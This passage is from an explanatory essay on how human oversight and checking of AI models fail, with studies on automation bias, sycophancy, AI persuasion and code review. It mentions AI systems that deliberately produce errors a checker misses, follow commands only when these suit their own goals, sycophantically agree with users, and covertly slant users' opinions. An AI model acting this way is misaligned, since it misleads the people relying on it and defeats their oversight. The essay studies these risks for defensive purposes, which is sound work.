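System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. In the accounts office, the losses might be stolen money and a supplier who stops delivering, and one hazard is a payment order that lists an account not belonging to the supplier. The second step is to map who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The third is to look for unsafe control actions, and the fourth is to work out what could cause them.

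A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, it is taken when harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Harmful actions include those of the wrong size or in the wrong direction. Duration matters only for continuous actions, such as holding a payment, but not for sending one.

| Control action | Missing | Harmful | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
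|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a payment | A valid bill stays unpaid | Money goes to a fraudster | Money leaves before the goods arrive | Does not apply |
| Hold a payment | A fraudulent payment goes out | A valid payment is late | The hold comes after the transfer | The hold ends before anyone confirms the new account |

The most dangerous error is sending a harmful payment for a model that acts, and failing to hold one for a model that checks. The company can find some harmful payments in its bank records, but a failure to hold a payment leaves no record of its own. An auditor who reviews only the payments that the checker held will find its false alarms but none of the frauds it passed.

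The fourth step includes cases where the controller acts correctly but the action has no effect. For example, the model may hold a payment that the banking software releases at midnight anyway. Other causes are in the feedback, such as a supplier file that nobody has updated.

STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail or not suit the situation. In the loss formula, a good safeguard lowers the calculated loss from a failure by reducing the escape share. The company needs both methods, since STPA can reveal failures missing from the formula but gives no probabilities for deciding which of forty unsafe actions to fix first.

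Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst may still miss hazards within them. They also report that in every comparison they cite, STPA found everything older methods found and more, though this is the judgement of the method's own developers.

### STPA applied to AI

Researchers have recently applied the method to AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, suggest that wrong timing and wrong duration may be especially hard to prevent because people and AI systems work at different speeds. For example, an acting model could pay a day's 400 invoices before the clerk has finished reading about the first one.

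Barrett and colleagues analyse a person controlling a process that contains an AI system. They leave out AI controllers and AI that assists a human controller, so their analysis fits a model that acts under supervision better than one that advises or checks. They state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, but one of their scenarios involves a misaligned system that follows commands only when these do not interfere with its own goals. The thermostat formulas assume that the heater behaves the same way whatever the thermometer measures, and such a system breaks that assumption. A model that misbehaves deliberately may produce exactly the errors that the checker does not look for.

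Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, extend the method to produce enforceable rules. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a conflicting work meeting but discloses the reason in its email to colleagues. Starting from the loss of privacy, the researchers derive a requirement that emails contain only essential details, then turn it into a rule about which data may reach the email tool.

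Software outside the agent would intercept each use of a tool and apply rules that block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and send the rest to the user for approval. For invoices, it could block any payment to an account missing from the supplier file, require a phone call after a change of account, allow small payments to known accounts, and send everything else to the clerk for approval. Users would have to confirm only actions that could lead to a real loss, which would limit approval fatigue.

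Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the calendar system with a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found a leak of private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is evidence that the rules are sound, but the team had not yet built the software to enforce them in real agents. The guarantee also depends on data being accurately labeled as private or public. If a label is wrong, the software correctly applies the rules to the wrong data, just as a thermostat with a faulty thermometer holds the room at the wrong temperature.

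Anyone who relies on a checker therefore has to analyse the checker too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four categories to a language-model tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards the paper identifies include an unlogged call to the model, governing instructions that change between runs, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed before validation errors are resolved. Most of these are faults in the software around the model, so a better aligned model would not remove them.

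## What happens when the model advises?

When a model advises, a person decides whether to act on its output, so the escape share depends largely on how sceptical that person is. Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether an AI that only answers questions is safer than one that acts. Part of the answer comes from experiments on how often people follow wrong advice.

### Tools and agents

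Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an early case for AI that only gives answers in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The essay explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky was then helping to run, did not recommend an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can ignore it.

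In Karnofsky's account, a *tool* and an *agent* both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, whereas the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can replace the action with an explanation and keep most of the benefit. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because it isn't instructed to bring the result about. If it needed more data, it could recommend what to collect instead of collecting it.

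The argument is weakest where it treats the explanation as neutral. Google Maps draws every route the same way, but a language model writes both the recommendation and the case for it, and its developers train it partly on which answers people prefer. If raters preferred confident answers, the model may tell the clerk that a new bank account is genuine without mentioning any doubt. It can mislead like this without pursuing any goal in the outside world. A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised a separate problem, which is that people would gain most from complicated plans they follow without really understanding, and such plans are hard for a person to check.

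Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that people will turn tool AIs into agents. One reason is economic. If the clerk's review takes up 80% of the time spent on each invoice, a faster model can save at most 20%, but removing the clerk saves 80%. As models improve, the person may also become the main source of error. In chess contests between human-computer teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake.

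The other reason is that agency makes a system more capable. A system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run next learns more from the same effort. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool.

The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it. The tool itself might even recommend this. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses every available resource, including the AI. If the company asked its advisory model how to reduce late payments, the model might honestly recommend that it be allowed to pay the invoices.

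But Gwern's comparison of abilities assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and a misaligned agent may not have. The economic argument also predicts what people will choose, not what is safe. An accounts office with 30 days to pay each bill gains little from speed, so it might keep its clerk longer than a trading firm would. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change.

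*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a way to build the neutrality that Karnofsky took for granted. Its "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by weighing those theories. If it gave a weight of 0.7 to the theory that the packaging supplier really changed banks and 0.3 to the theory that the note is a fraud, it would report a 70% chance that the payment will reach the supplier, whether or not the clerk wants to hear that. The paper also proposes using such a system as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

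In theory, the data and the starting assumptions fix one correct probability for each question, so a hidden preference cannot affect the answer. A trained network only approximates that probability, and nobody can yet guarantee that its errors are harmless. Accurate forecasts can also change what they predict. A forecast that a supplier will go bankrupt may drive away its customers and so cause the bankruptcy.

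### Wrong advice in the cockpit and the hospital

Companies today take advice from ordinary language models, so their protection against bad advice still depends on the person who receives it. Some of the best evidence on how people handle advice from machines is older than language models. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. One group of pilots had no aid, another had a status display that showed the icing condition, and the rest had a command display that showed what to do about it.

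Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially when the display gave commands and when the icing was unfamiliar. A later meta-analysis of automation experiments found a similar pattern. For invoices, this suggests that an adviser that reports "this account is not in the supplier's file" is better than one that reports "pay" or "do not pay", because the clerk has to work out what the fact means.

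A model could also withhold a prediction that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 US clinicians. They read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or a combination. These diseases are treated differently. After three cases without help, the clinicians read six with a model that scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. About half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the model withheld scores that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

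These are the results for the diseases on which the model was mostly wrong:

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's inaccurate score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians made the wrong decision 38% of the time without a model and 50% of the time when they saw bad scores, so the bad scores added about 12 percentage points. An escape share of 0.5 would overstate their effect because it includes errors that clinicians make without the model.

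The model's deferrals eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm before starting that it meant nothing about the patient. An invoice clerk could similarly assume that the bank account was correct if the model commented only on the amount and the order. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before regained their full accuracy when the model deferred, although that group was also older and included more physicians, which might explain the difference.

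The experiment probably overstates the benefit of withholding scores, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which ones to withhold. In practice, a model has to estimate when it is wrong. It might not withhold an answer if the error comes from a slant, since it can give a slanted answer with high confidence.

### Who speaks first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied whether the doctor or the model gave a view first. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs. The scores were marks for the whole diagnostic reasoning, not the share of diagnoses that were correct. Doctors who saw the model's view first scored 85%, and those who gave their own view first scored 82% after revising it. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources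 such as medical databases and Google. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

The overall gap between the two orders could also be due to chance, since the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Doctors who saw the model's view first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

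The model was sometimes wrong, and the closest measure of the harm comes from doctors who answered first and then revised. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The 8% is not the share of wrong suggestions that doctors followed, because it leaves out the ones they rejected. One doctor noticed that the model had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F, which is below the threshold. The model agreed as soon as the doctor objected. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that agrees so easily may also agree with a doctor who is mistaken.

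The doctors' views swayed the model, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if the doctor had entered them first, but only 3% of the time if the model had answered first. Everett and colleagues connect this influence with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human preferences can encourage.

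Agreement from a model that has already seen the user's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. A clerk who gives the model an invoice and writes "this looks fine to me, do you agree?" gets a less independent second opinion. If the model goes first, the clerk may anchor on its answer instead. The safest order is for the clerk to note a decision privately, give the model only the invoice, and then compare the two answers.

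### Advice over months

The doctors in these experiments saw a handful of cases each, while the clerk sees hundreds every week. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes through repeated use. They split the effect of advice at a given time into two parts:

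total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when people get advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change from having had the advice all along. Suppose advice raises the share of invoices the clerk handles correctly by 7 percentage points on the first day, but after six months the clerk has stopped opening the attachments and the gain is only 2 points. The habituation effect is then −5 points, and a one-day trial would miss it. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the advice after long use with people who never had it. If the clerk does worse alone than before the model was introduced, the company has lost some of its ability to catch the model's failures.

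Habituation can also help, because people may learn where a model is weak and rely on it less there. However, they can learn this only from errors that someone discovers.

### Advice that argues

Unlike the displays in the icing and respiratory-failure experiments, a language model can argue, and can do it very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On UK policy questions, the models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

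The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

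A clerk who reads ten plausible reasons to trust a new bank account is in a similar position. The company could require short advice that names the record behind each claim, so that the clerk has less to check and knows where to look. It could also require the model to be accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that a simple instruction to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote the theories.

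People may resist a model's advice less than a colleague's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it, and the model persuaded them more.

Evidence on whether warnings make AI less persuasive is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot became less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested when people learned that it was meant to persuade them and saw its instructions. A plain label had little effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a warning about persuasion did not detectably weaken an AI's arguments against conspiracy theories. Those arguments relied heavily on evidence, so knowing their purpose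 may have given people little reason to reject them. A company also can't warn people about a slant that the model acquired in training if nobody has noticed it.

Persuasion can be much weaker in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For one group, a chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also found no evidence that the persuasive power seen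 in studies has carried over to the real world.

This is less comforting for advice at work, because the clerk asks about a payment when a decision is due, whereas the political topic came up only when a user happened to raise it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied a situation closer to the clerk's. Participants chose a book using a search engine or an AI model, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the model nearly tripled the rate at which they chose sponsored books.

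The persuasive effect also doesn't have to last as long to cause harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Someone following bad advice would have made a payment long before then.

### One slant, many users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If a model used that widely has a slant, it does a different kind of harm than one bad adviser does, because its errors push users in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

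Suppose 10,000 companies each ask a different consultant how to settle a disputed charge. The consultants' errors have a standard deviation of 10 euros and favour suppliers as often as buyers. If the errors are independent, the average error across all the companies is typically about 10 / √10,000, or 0.10 euros. If the companies instead all use one model that errs by 10 euros in the supplier's favour, the average error is 10 euros.

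Using several models may not solve this, because developers train them on similar data and in similar ways. If n advisers have errors with standard deviation σ, and any two advisers' errors have correlation c, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √(c + (1 − c) / n)

With 10,000 advisers and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 3.2 euros, some 30 times as much as with independent advisers.

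A shared slant is also harder for users to notice. A company whose consultant recommends overly generous settlements can spot the problem by comparing its settlements with its competitors'. If the company and its competitors all take advice from the same model, their settlements will be similarly generous and will seem normal. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses the term "manufactured consensus" for a related effect, in which biases built into chatbots shape users' opinions without their awareness.

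A model with a fixed political slant could matter even if its effect were small, because it would push everyone in the same direction. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million voters is a million people. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment instead opposed whatever each person already believed, so it pushed some people left and others right. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence just by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

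One advantage of sharing a model is that a single correction reaches everyone. An auditor can give the model a thousand disputed charges and measure its slant directly, which nobody could do with 10,000 consultants. But the auditor needs a standard for a fair settlement that does not come from the model or from a market that already follows the model's advice.

### Advice at speed

A person can reject bad advice only if they have time to examine it. The US military's Maven system, made by Palantir, helps identify targets, and a human formally decides whether to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds or less, but many people can review targets in parallel, so the average does not show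 how long anyone spent on each.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Its role is still not publicly known. If the cause was outdated intelligence, a perfectly aligned model could have passed on the same error, just as an invoice model would use a wrong price from the order.

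Amodei's statement describes Maven's nominal position. Its effective position depends on whether reviewers had enough time and independent information to reject a target. Investigators could estimate this from records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what they consulted besides Maven, and how many targets they rejected.

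## What happens when the model drafts?

Unlike advice, a draft sets the default. Unless the clerk steps in, the payment uses the amount and account that the model chose. Approving the draft takes one click, while changing the account means opening the supplier's file, finding the right number and typing it in.

Omissions are also harder to see in a draft. Suppose the model leaves out a credit note that should have reduced the bill by 600 euros. Everything on the screen is accurate, so the clerk will notice the omission only by working out what a complete payment should contain. Similarly, *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with an opinionated AI assistant stop drawing ideas from memory and instead judge and extend the ideas that the AI offers.

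People may edit fluent drafts less. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had researchers edit abstracts for a hypothetical conference. Those who did not know an abstract's source edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, often because the AI's text seemed more readable. When researchers were told the source, the gap closed, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. The light editing may have been reasonable, since reviewers' decisions did not depend on the source.

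### When correcting takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how 2,784 online workers handle errors in AI suggestions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The worker had to say whether each figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

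The researchers randomly varied three things. Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some workers could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, the researchers found no difference in accuracy.

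Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but a company would not, because rejecting a good payment takes the clerk a few extra minutes while approving a bad one may cost 5,000 euros. Making corrections laborious can therefore raise the escape share even when accuracy stays the same. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. Having the clerk enter every account number would also remove the difference in effort between accepting a suggestion and correcting it.

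The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules about which emissions to count. Each rate comes from very few tables, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Many alignment failures would resemble the errors that workers caught least often. If the model settles every disputed charge in the supplier's favour, the amounts contain no typing errors, and the clerk has to know the contract to spot the problem.

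Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. Sceptical workers were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers knew the attitudes of only 1,230 workers, who had answered a survey a week earlier. The rest performed much like the workers who viewed AI favourably. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference.

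The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. It may also understate the problem in an office. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, and every screen included a question about whether the figure was correct, so participants had more reason to stay alert than a clerk who receives drafts that are nearly always right.

### Drafts that change the writer's mind

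The workers could check each figure against a table. When the draft is an argument, the reviewer often has only their own opinion to judge it by, and the draft may change that opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

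Some of the same researchers have since found the effect on other topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which involved 2,582 people and were led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a third had no help. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group without help. The list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions, so rejecting a draft may not fully protect the person who reads it.

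The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions. Most people had not noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

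These experiments measured only short-term effects and were not designed to explain the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

A slanted draft could also weaken later reviews. Suppose the model drafts the company's replies to suppliers and presents every concession as fair. If the clerk gradually comes to agree, the company loses the independent judgement that was supposed to catch the slant. Editing may not remove the slant either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared the impressions readers formed of the same writers from the writers' own words and from AI-assisted text. The assistance distorted those impressions even though the writers had edited and approved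 the text.

### Human review of AI-written code

The most evidence about drafting at scale comes from software, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and programmers keep detailed records of reviews. A programmer or an AI agent submits a change as a *pull request*, a draft that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

Few studies directly count the defects that people catch. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers worked with an AI assistant, and only two caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could impersonate another user. The second asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. The sample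 is too small to give a reliable catch rate, but it illustrates how easily people fail to notice that a safeguard is missing when nobody asked for it. Adding an AI reviewer does not solve this, since the best ones in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) catch only about a third of known defects.

Larger studies measure how people review, but don't count what they miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

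The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. With the growth in volume, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. The AI-authored changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to merging.

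It is less clear whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. He et al. found no increase, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public projects over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines by the end. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code spent longer in a queue.

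Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

Even active reading time is weak evidence of careful review. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reading code. Humans had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some as AI-generated. Participants looked at the code with that label for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex, but their eye movements showed no sign that they inspected it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them.

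Human review has become more common in some settings. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in public projects, the share of merged agent-written changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, matching the rate for human-written code. This is compatible with the results of Yu and colleagues, because reviewers can check more changes while checking each one less carefully.

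The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as independent, and less if not. A good reason not to count them is that a developer who forgot to ask for an access check may also forget to look for one.

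### Why defects outlast approval

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, both measures capture only defects that someone noticed, and He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss many.

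Many defects have no visible effect until a particular input triggers them. Suppose the model drafts a program that matches invoices to orders, and the program mishandles one invoice in 10,000. A reviewer who tests it on 20 invoices has about a 0.2% chance of seeing the error. If the program processes 400 invoices a day, there is a 45% chance that the error will not occur in the first 20 working days. A missing access check can stay hidden much longer, because the program works normally until somebody exploits it.

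Approval can prolong this, since people have less reason to reread code that has already passed review. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI-authored changes had introduced and found 22.7% of them still present in the latest code, some after more than nine months. The issues include both malfunctions and "code smells", meaning awkward code that is harder to maintain. AI-authored changes fixed more code smells than they introduced.

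Code that remains in use is not necessarily sound. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study by Xia and Miller in which programmers removed agents' code at about the same rate as human code but corrected it more often. Quick approval is not a reliable sign of quality either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports that faster merging and higher acceptance of agents' bug fixes were not consistently associated with better code afterwards.

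In the loss formula, late discovery lowers the reversal share. If the clerk approves a draft that puts the wrong account in the record of a supplier that bills once a year, the first sign of the error may come long after the approval, when the clerk may no longer remember the draft.

### Where to put the approval

A company could ask for approval earlier, before the model finishes a draft. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, June 2026) tested such a workflow with AI agents that carried out social-science studies from research question to manuscript. In one version, the agents worked without human approval. In the other, a researcher approved the question and the method before seeing the results, then decided whether to publish.

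Each version ran 100 times across four datasets, and three experts graded the output without knowing which version had produced it. They found critical failures in 72% of the runs without approval and 16% of the runs with it. Human approval does not explain the whole difference, because the second version also used fixed code for the data and statistics, while the first let the model write that code. A smaller experiment, with 20 runs in each condition, separated the two changes. These are its failure rates:

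| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Model-written code | 45% | 70% |

Both changes seem to help, but the evidence for human approval alone is weak. With fixed code, adding human approval reduced failures from seven to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scoring also favoured the version with approval, because a run counted as a success if the researcher withheld a flawed paper, which is useful but does not produce a good paper. In 35% of the runs with approval, the method lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures.

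The experiment did not compare early approval with late approval, so it cannot show that timing mattered. In one of the paper's examples, a study of the effect of health insurance on inflammation passed the first approval. A statistical test then showed that the comparison was invalid, but the researcher did not stop the study until the final approval, after the results were available.

Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not observe how long the researchers spent on each approval, what they focused on, or whether different researchers would have disagreed. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a clerk who has fifteen seconds per payment.

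The case for early approval rests more on how people judge finished work. Someone who has seen an attractive result may be tempted to excuse the method behind it, which is why many scientists commit to a method in advance. A plan is also shorter than the work it produces. In the accounts office, a manager could approve written rules for settling disputed charges before the model drafts any of the year's 10,000 settlements. If the rules always favour suppliers, the manager can notice this by reading one page.

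But approving the rules does not ensure that the model follows them, and approval would not reveal a wrong account number in a later draft. The company still needs to check each payment before it goes out.

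## What happens when the model checks?

A model can also do the checking, in place of the clerk or alongside them. It does harm only when a payment is already faulty, which happens less than once a day at the invoice company, so its failures can go unnoticed. If the checker stopped recognising fraudulent account changes, the next day's payments would look just like last week's, and when a fraud did arrive, the checker would approve it.

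Even after the company discovers the loss, it may not suspect the checker. The clerk who prepared the payment is the obvious culprit, so the company may retrain the clerk and leave the checker unchanged.

### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* is a faulty payment that the checker passes, and a *false alarm* is a good payment that it holds. A stricter checker usually has fewer misses but more false alarms. Because faults are rare, the checker can easily hold more good payments than faulty ones.

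Suppose 200 of the year's 100,000 payments are faulty, and the checker catches 99% of them but also holds 5% of the good payments. It then holds 198 faulty payments and 4,990 good ones, so only about one held payment in 26 is faulty. A clerk who keeps finding nothing wrong learns to release held payments without looking. If the clerk does this half the time, 101 faulty payments go out, 99 that the checker caught and two that it missed.

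A less sensitive checker could protect the company better. If it caught only 90% of the faults but held just 0.1% of the good payments, it would hold 180 faulty payments and about 100 good ones. The clerk would have good reason to investigate each hold, and only 20 faults would get through.

Some checks are worth having despite many false alarms. In breast screening, for example, a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall. More than 99% of scans show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. The French programme rereads scans that the first reader considers negative. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a study of 55,589 scans in which rereading led to 183 additional recalls, and 12 of those, about one in 15, led to a cancer diagnosis.

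### When two checks miss the same faults

A company worried about misses might add a second check. If each check misses 1% of faults and they fail independently, together they miss only 0.01%. But the checks may share a weakness. In a *correlated failure*, two parts of a process fail on the same cases, so the second gives less protection than its own error rate suggests.

A simple model from reliability engineering divides each check's misses into two parts. A share β has a common cause that defeats both checks at once, and the rest are independent. If each check misses a fraction q of the faults, then approximately

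share that both miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each check misses 1% of faults (q) and 10% of those misses have a common cause (β), both checks miss 0.1% of faults through the common cause and about 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%) through independent misses. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times what it would be if all misses were independent.

A third check with the same weakness would lower the total only slightly, from 0.108% to 0.100%, because it reduces only the independent part. Halving the common-cause share to 5% would lower the total to 0.059%. The company would therefore gain more from a check that uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, than from another model reading the same invoice.

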